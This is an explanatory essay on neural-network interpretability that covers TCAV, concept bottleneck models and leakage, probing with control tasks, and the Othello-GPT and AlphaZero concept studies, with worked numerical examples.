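*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method that defines a concept by a set of examples. A user can therefore add a concept to the list by collecting pictures, and thirty pictures were enough in some of the paper's tests.

In the example of stripes and zebras, the user collects striped pictures and random ones, then trains a simple classifier to find a flat boundary between the activations that the two groups produce at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the activations of the striped pictures.

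The next step is to ask, for each zebra picture x, how fast the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here ∇h(x) lists how much the zebra score changes for a small increase in each unit, and v has length 1. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8).

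| Zebra picture | Effect of unit 1 on the zebra score | Effect of unit 2 on the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22 |

S(x) is positive for four of the five pictures, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so picture 5 counts as much as picture 4, and a concept with a tiny but consistent influence could score 1.

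Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the boundary many times, typically 500, each time against different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for classifying zebras.

Kim et al. also checked TCAV against networks whose use of two concepts, the image and the caption, could be measured separately. They trained the networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption written in each picture, and in some of the training sets many captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one had learned to use the image or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results, which is good evidence that the method can compare concepts when the user already knows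 the candidates.

### Different examples, different explanations

In the bird classifier, the TCAV score for "beak" depends on where the boundary falls. Unit C and the sum A + B both single out the heron, but the network uses only the sum. If the boundary relies on A + B, moving along the concept's direction raises the bird score for every bird, so the TCAV score is 1. If the boundary relies on C, the concept's direction is at right angles to the first one, and moving along it doesn't change the bird score, so the TCAV score is 0.

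Something similar happens in real networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they compared the TCAV directions from the two parts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was only about 0.08, although the directions were fairly good at picking out their concepts within their own parts.

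Network dissection was also unstable. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names with the two sets. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's score for the other set's concept was usually below 0.04, which suggests that most of these units were not responding to both concepts. They suspect the names differ because concepts appear at different rates in the two sets. Dogs, for example, are in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

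They also found that concepts can be harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" using toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. On a measure of accuracy where 100% is perfect, the network scored 43.3% for bathrooms, while simple classifiers trained to find the five concepts scored between 9.6% and 39.9%. If the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising showers, we would expect showers to be easier to recognise than bathrooms. Across the whole Broden dataset, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

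Differences in the amount of data may explain some of this gap. Broden has an average of 491 examples of each object, while the scene classifier learned from roughly 4,900 pictures of each scene. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt explanations that treat every listed concept as a step in the network's reasoning, because the concept and the class may only occur together.

### Does a longer list solve the problem?

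The CLIP-Dissect method does not need labelled pixels. As *From Colors to Classes* (2025) describes it, the user supplies unlabelled pictures and a list of words. CLIP estimates how well each word fits each picture, and the method gives each unit the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most. Because no one has to label pixels for each word, the list can be far longer. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) uses a list of 30,427 words, about 25 times as many as Broden has. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed labels with models that can outline whatever a phrase describes.

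These methods can still assign only names that somebody supplies. *CFM* (2026), which introduces a vision model with named concepts, merges several sources into one large vocabulary and acknowledges that its naming step assumes this vocabulary is rich enough.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) name units without a fixed list of concepts. A language model proposes a concept for a unit, an image generator makes pictures of that concept, and the unit's activations on those pictures guide the next proposal. They report that, on average, predefined vocabularies had missed 25% of the concepts they found. Fixed lists therefore leave out human concepts, and an open vocabulary can recover some of them.

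The method can miss machine-specific concepts. Suppose a unit responds to a plumage texture that nobody has ever distinguished. The language model might propose "brown barred feathers", and pictures generated from that name might well activate the unit because some of them happen to contain the texture. The name would get a good score, and researchers would miss the new concept. A long series of failed proposals would be more informative, since it would at least suggest that the unit has no short description.

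Longer lists also produce more accidental matches. If an irrelevant word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the cut-off for a given unit, a list of 1,197 words gives 0.12 accidental matches per unit on average, and a list of 30,427 gives about three. A researcher who lengthens the list needs to raise the cut-off as well.

People also struggle with explanations that use many concepts at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people pictures together with lists of concepts. When the list had 8 concepts, participants recognised 71.7% of those present in a picture, but with 32 they recognised only 56.8%. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

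### What a result allows a researcher to conclude

Network dissection names a unit after the concept on the list that overlaps most with the unit's highest activations on the pictures tested. A high TCAV score that passes the significance test means that, for most pictures of a class, a small move along the direction that separates the concept's examples from random pictures would raise the class score. Neither result shows that the word is the best description of what the network represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the suits CEOs wear.

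A negative TCAV result means only that the test found no consistent influence along that direction at that layer. The network may ignore the concept, or may use it in another layer or along another direction, as the bird classifier does when the boundary relies on C. A negative result is more convincing if it holds across several layers and sets of examples.

A unit that matches no concept on the list is the hardest to interpret. It may represent a human concept that is missing from the list, or one that is too rare or too common to reach the cut-off. It may be one of many units that share a concept, or it may do nothing useful. It may also represent a machine-specific concept, but the lack of a match doesn't favor this explanation over the others.

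### When one named concept is enough

Specialists often have a particular concept in mind, and a method that tests only that concept may be all they need. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give those aneurysms less weight.

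She had a short list of signs with agreed medical meanings, and the result pointed to a likely cause of a known error. This was useful to her even without a complete account of the network.

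## Can a model be made to reason only in listed human concepts?

TCAV and network dissection look for listed concepts in networks that learned without the list, so they can't rule out that a network also relies on something else. A concept bottleneck model has the list built in. Its first part scores each listed concept, and its second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. If this works as intended, the model can't rely on a machine-specific concept.

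### How a concept bottleneck works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, then train each unit to match people's labels for its concept. In a bird classifier, one unit might score "black wings" and another "hooked beak", and the later layers predict the species from these scores alone.

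They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concept labels, and the second part separately learns to predict the answer from people's labels.
- In sequential training, the first part learns in the same way, but the second part then learns from the scores that the first part produces.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the training procedure minimises (error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts). If λ is small, the network can distort its concept scores in whatever way helps it get the answer right.

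One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

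The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task and reduced it by only a few percentage points on the bird task. This was encouraging at the time because earlier bottleneck models had been much less accurate than ordinary networks.

It also let people correct the model's reasoning. A radiologist who sees that the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur can change the score, and the second part then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But one joint model, trained with a small λ, got slightly worse when they corrected its scores. This was an early sign that the scores could mean something other than their names suggested.

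### When the list leaves something out

A bottleneck can be both strict and accurate only if its list is complete, meaning that once you know the concepts, seeing the input tells you almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, the condition is

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

where X is the input, C the true concept labels and Y the answer. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Suppose the photographs show equal numbers of four animals:

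| Animal | Four legs | Fur | Scales | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Newt | yes | no | no | no |
| Dog | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cat | yes | yes | no | no |

If the list contains only "four legs" and "fur", lizards and newts have identical labels. A model that uses only the labels can get every dog and cat right but only half of the lizards and newts, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. The labels leave one bit of uncertainty about the answer for half of the photographs and none for the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. The photograph itself would remove that uncertainty, so I(Y; X | C) = 0.5 bits. Adding "scales" to the list reduces this to zero.

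### How a score can carry more than its concept

Yet a bottleneck model with the incomplete list could reach 100%, because each score is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose the model gives "four legs" a score of 0.74 for lizards and 0.71 for the other animals. Someone reading the scores would correctly conclude that the model detects four legs on every animal. But the second part can calculate 100 × (score − 0.725), which is 1.5 for lizards and −1.5 for the rest, and output "reptile" whenever the result is positive. Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent this, because both would become "yes".

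Corrections would also make predictions worse. If a user confirms that a newt has four legs by changing the four-legs score from 0.71 to 1, the calculation gives 27.5, and the model now classifies the newt as a reptile with high confidence.

Researchers call this leakage. A score has task leakage if it carries more information about the answer than the true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true label for a concept and Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it. All four animals have four legs, so the true label carries no information about whether an animal is a reptile. The score carries 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine whether each of the four is a reptile.

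Inter-concept leakage means that the score carries extra information about a different concept:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The same thing happens in the example, where a "four legs" score of 0.74 is enough to tell that the animal has no fur. On average, the score carries 0.31 bits of information about fur, while the true label carries none.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not a listed concept, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

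Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage happens in sequential training as well as in joint training, where the first part learns with the answers in view. Using a collection of handwritten digits with no fours or fives, they trained a model to score each picture for "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these scores. The true labels for both concepts were "no" for every picture, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. This happened because a score reflects how far a picture is from the boundary between, say, fours and everything else, and that distance depends on what the picture looks like.

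*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding the scores brought accuracy back to about 50% on datasets whose concepts held no information about the answer. But rounding doesn't solve the problem completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the pictures. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 groups, so a long list of concepts can identify an input fairly closely even if none of them is relevant.

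### Was there ever a bottleneck?

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, one unit could encode the whole input and still meet the objective.

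Researchers tested whether models use only the listed concepts by deliberately leaving relevant factors off the list. In one task, models had to identify an object's shape, and the list omitted its horizontal position. An ordinary network's activations removed 35.0% of the uncertainty about that position, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The figure for a standard bottleneck model was 28.1%, so the bottleneck blocked rather little of this information. The bottleneck's units even carried some information about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

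Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for any variation in a unit that its concept's label could not predict. The strongest penalty removed all measured leakage but cut accuracy on the shape task from 99.9% to 24.9%. The listed concepts predicted shape poorly, so nearly all of the standard model's success had depended on leakage.

This task is an extreme case. On bird photographs, with a list of twelve groups of attributes, the same penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%, though it didn't remove all the leakage. The accuracy of the concept scores barely changed (96.3% before, 95.8% after), so a user who checked only whether the scores matched their labels would have had little chance of noticing the leakage.

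### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that bottleneck models leak but argues that this is not always a fault. Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts then has to be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to allow what he calls benign leakage, which meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the model's concept layer that stays the same when a user corrects the concepts. The first condition, sufficiency, is that R supplies the task information missing from the list:

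I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localisation, is that the answer depends on each listed concept only through the part that a correction changes. In the reptile example, the model could use its "four legs" score only to record whether the animal has four legs, and use a separate, unnamed unit to tell lizards from newts. Confirming that a newt has four legs would then no longer turn it into a reptile.

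Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers that the model gives when all its concept scores are set to their true values. He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 listed attributes. A hybrid model, which had 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The hybrid's concept scores were about as accurate as the bottleneck's, and correcting them improved its answers more.

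He also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the strict model shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

The improvement from corrections is good evidence that a model with leakage can still be corrected. The overlap is weaker evidence that the hybrid reasons like the strict model, because many small weights can together matter more than a few large ones. If five named units each add 1 to a species' score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.02, the unnamed units contribute twice as much in total. The hybrid's unnamed units presumably account for most of its 26-point advantage.

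Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks. This seems wrong for a strict bottleneck. If it calls a newt a reptile, the listed concepts fully explain why it gave that answer, though not why the answer is wrong. The hybrid may well be better for a doctor who wants to correct the model's reading of a known sign, but an auditor who needs to know that nothing outside the list affected a decision would need the strict bottleneck.

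*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

Adding unnamed units to a model does not by itself ensure that each named unit represents only its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model two of the three concepts it needed and one unnamed unit. The unnamed unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two listed concepts.

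In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had more success by restricting which concepts could affect which answers and randomly switching off the unnamed channel during training to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. The task was to classify pictures of clothes using eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all counted as "tops", so even the true concept labels allowed only 60% accuracy. A standard bottleneck scored 91.2%, but its accuracy fell to about 60% as the researchers corrected its concept predictions. Their own model scored 92.4% with the unnamed channel and 57.1% without it.

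### When a language model writes the list

Incomplete lists cause much of the trouble, so one response is to make them longer. In a label-free bottleneck, a language model suggests concepts for the task and CLIP replaces human labellers, as it does in CLIP-Dissect, so the list can contain hundreds of concepts. Someone must still be able to put each concept into English, and CLIP must be able to recognise it. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that even the longer lists are incomplete.

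*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) tested such a model on sorting pictures into 100 categories using 892 concepts that a language model had written. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a trout might get the labels of a tractor, and retrained each model. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so a model that relied on its concepts should have fallen to chance accuracy, which is 1%. A strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts did, but the label-free model still got 65.3% right, about as many as with the correct labels.

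The label-free method normally discards concepts it can't predict well. Park had to turn this check off because it would have removed all the shuffled concepts. The result therefore shows how much information the scores can carry when their names are meaningless, not that the names are meaningless in normal use. But Park also found signs of leakage with the correct labels. On a similar task with ten categories, correcting 50 of 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% and raised the strict model's from 86.8% to 89.3%.

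Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts, but it accounts for which ones tend to occur together. With the correct labels it scored 65.5% on the 100-category task, slightly above the label-free model's 64.8%, and with shuffled labels it fell to chance. So accuracy doesn't always require leakage. But the model used 892 concepts, and most people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted no more than 32 in an explanation.

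Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model reasons with its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design, but only because that design predicts the answer from the image rather than from the concepts.

### What might be leaking?

If a model does better than the true concept labels allow, it must be using information from outside the listed vocabulary. A user who saw only the concept scores would miss this. The experiments don't support the further conclusion that the model has concepts no human holds.

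In most of these cases, the missing information has an ordinary name. The reptile classifier needs "scales", and the model in Almudévar and colleagues' first task was encoding shape and position. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that their unnamed channel varied most for classes that could not be told apart using the listed concepts, such as T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots. It was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the listed concepts were enough to identify.

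The bird results could also be explained without any concept that birdwatchers don't have. The hybrid model had only 22 attributes, but the full list of 112 identifies every species perfectly, partly because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels. The other 90 attributes could therefore supply everything missing from the short list, although the results don't show that the 500 unnamed units learned them.

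Leaked information does not have to be a concept. In the experiment with fours and fives, the scores reflected the general appearance of the digits, which happened to help tell odd from even. A model could also leak an incidental pattern in the dataset, such as the background behind a particular species.

A researcher who suspects that a leaky model uses a machine-specific concept could add plausible human concepts to the list and test whether a strict bottleneck then performs as well. If it does, the missing information was probably nameable. If a gap remains after many attempts, her suspicion becomes more reasonable, but she would still have to find what the model is using and show that it sorts new cases consistently.

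## What does it show when a probe finds a human concept?

Most networks have no built-in list of concepts. To find out whether such a network has a particular human concept, researchers often train a probe to predict the concept from the network's activations. Experiments on language models and on networks that play board games show that a probe can score high when the network doesn't have the concept and low when it does.

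### How a linear probe works

The researcher collects inputs and labels them, for example with 1 for each photograph that shows a beak and 0 for the others. She runs them through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation h at one layer. A linear probe takes the activation's value along a direction w and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

Training adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. For a yes-or-no label, a high score means yes. If the label is a quantity, such as how far ahead one chess player is, the score is the prediction. A non-linear probe is a small network with at least one extra layer between the activation and the prediction.

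The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. For yes-or-no labels, she counts the correct answers and compares the total with chance. For quantities, the usual measure is

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose the true values for three chess positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while guessing the average every time would give 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. So r² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

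### Has the probe just learned the task?

A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. For example, many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word can memorise its part of speech, even if the network doesn't represent grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

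| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Non-linear, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 |

The non-linear probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn nonsense labels almost as well. ELMo's first layer seems to represent grammar better when measured by accuracy, but the second seems better when measured by selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to tell apart in the first layer.

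Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but selectivity has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't look much like language, because it gives each word only one tag, while an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that seemed the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Activations normally contain the identity of the word, so success on random tags can reflect what is in the network as well as the probe's ability to memorise. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe's score, but selectivity doesn't measure how much grammar a network has.

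### Information can be present without being used

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain some information in an accessible form. The original photograph already contains everything a network could extract from it. An encrypted copy contains the same information, although nobody could find the beak by looking at it. A layer therefore can't add information about beaks, only make it easier to extract. A linear probe measures how easily that information can be extracted.

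The network may not use what the probe finds, just as the bird classifier doesn't use unit C. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) sets up a similar situation with real text. The task is to decide how two sentences are related, and in one version of the data every sentence has the same tense, so tense can't help. If a probe can still recover tense from the trained network, that isn't evidence that the network needs tense for the task.

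For some purposes, such as triggering a safety alarm, it may be enough that the information is present. Explaining the network's behaviour also requires an intervention.

### The Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 tiles. Each move adds a black or white disc and flips any opposing discs it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the tiles played, such as A4, and never saw the board or the rules.

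After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues showed that it had not simply memorised games. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on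 average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game. They concluded that the network used a non-linear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best results for each kind of probe at any layer:

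| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that recognised empty tiles but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 77%. The linear probes for black and white did no better than this.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose the network represents ownership along one direction, with m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and whose turn it is along another, with t = 1 for black and t = −1 for white. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe can only compute a·m + b·t + c, and it has to give a positive score to black discs and a negative one to white discs:

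- Black disc, black's turn: a + b + c > 0
- Black disc, white's turn: −a − b + c > 0
- White disc, black's turn: −a + b + c < 0
- White disc, white's turn: a − b + c < 0

Adding the first two lines gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. A probe for "mine" only has to read m.

Nanda and colleagues also used these directions to control the network. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile to the activations at each layer made the network treat an opponent's disc as the player's own. This reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more complicated method with the non-linear probe. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including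 LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

A familiar concept can therefore look absent when researchers test for it in the wrong frame. "Mine" is as human a concept as "black", so the low scores were not a sign of a machine-specific concept. In hindsight, "mine" is also the obvious choice, since the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", and they doubt that there is always a fact about which frame is natural. For example, a unit in a network that models physics might store the square of the distance between two objects. The unit would represent distance non-linearly but would linearly represent distance squared, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

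The board representation also doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Late in the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a second, simpler method when the board is crowded, though changing the board representation still affected its moves at that stage.

### Why not use a more flexible probe?

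A non-linear probe found the board even with the wrong labels. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that using probes flexible enough to find a concept in any form does not avoid the problem if their flexibility is unlimited.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than probing. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate steps and looks for a map that converts the network's activations into the values of those steps and back. To test the map, she runs the network on two inputs, replaces the value of one step in the first run with its value from the second, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues show that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any network match any algorithm perfectly.

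One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes what the algorithm would do with that input, and finds an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map therefore performs the entire computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

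Sutter and colleagues studied language models with random weights, which can't complete sentences like "Priya and Tom were in the garden, and Tom handed the spade to" with the right name. They still found maps that passed the intervention test for this task 100% of the time. So even a successful intervention proves little if the map is flexible enough.

The Othello results hold up fairly well against this objection. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes still got about 25% of tiles wrong on an untrained network, so they were not powerful enough to work out the board on their own. Nanda and colleagues' interventions are better evidence, because adding a fixed direction to the network's activations gives the researcher's tool much less room to produce the result itself. But there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes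 that concepts lie along directions and will miss any that don't.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT learned from random moves and only had to follow the rules. AlphaZero is a harder test for human concepts because it plays chess far better than any person and learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with formulas written by people, and added 116 of their own. They calculated each concept's value for up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained linear probes at all 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps.

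| Concept | Where and when linear probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 from about layer 10, after 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the layers |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalances in material | Best in early layers, then much worse in later ones once the network is well trained |
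| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Poor everywhere |

Probes began to detect many human concepts in AlphaZero at around 32,000 training steps, when its choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training must have made the concepts more accessible. This is strong evidence that a network can develop something close to human concepts without human examples.

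The probes' predictions rarely matched the human concepts exactly. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because a separate search deals with them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently looks ahead a little. The probe therefore found something similar to Stockfish's score but not identical to it.

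For most concepts, the scores stopped rising or fell after about layer 10, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list mainly described the earlier layers. The later layers might be choosing a move or computing something not on the list. The researchers also broke the activations down into components without using labels, and could not explain most of those in the later layers. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that were new to humans.

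McGrath and colleagues didn't intervene on these concepts, so their probes don't show which ones AlphaZero used. Chess concepts are also hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen away so that it can't be captured also puts the king in check.

### Do later layers become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, draw a much stronger conclusion from a similar decline. They conclude that the later layers of a chess network drift toward "alien" representations. The network has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They tested probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, at four of its 18 layers. Their best method was about 80–85% accurate in the early layers, but typically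 only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50%.

Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on it in all 18 comparisons. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes themselves may have learned patterns specific to ordinary chess.

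The decline across layers has at least three explanations that don't involve alien concepts.

**The network no longer needs the information.** In an earlier version of their AlphaZero study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) suggest that a network may use a concept in an intermediate step and then discard it. This would fit Lomasov and colleagues' results well. Their network produces a separate list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 79 symbols in its input, and their two linear methods used only the list from which the network estimates the chosen move's probability. By layer 15, that list may contain little besides the estimate.

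**The information is there but not along a direction.** McGrath and colleagues suggest this too, and the Othello results show how badly linear probes can do in that case. Lomasov and colleagues tried a non-linear probe that used all 79 lists, and its accuracy also fell in later layers. But it was a poor test. The probe could in principle have matched their ordinary linear classifier exactly by ignoring every list except one, yet it was 12 to 17 points less accurate on ordinary chess, most likely because it had too few examples to learn from.

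**The probes are too weak.** McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 training positions for each concept. Lomasov and colleagues drew theirs from a collection of 1,500 ordinary positions and had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. With 40 test positions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than any of the Chess960 drops. Every layer had the same data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why accuracy fell with depth. It could still contribute, because a concept that is represented more weakly in later layers would take more examples to find.

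The high early-layer scores are also less impressive than they look, because Lomasov and colleagues report no control task and no comparison with the raw board or an untrained network. A knight outpost depends on where the pieces stand, so a probe might recognise one from a layer that does little more than copy the board.

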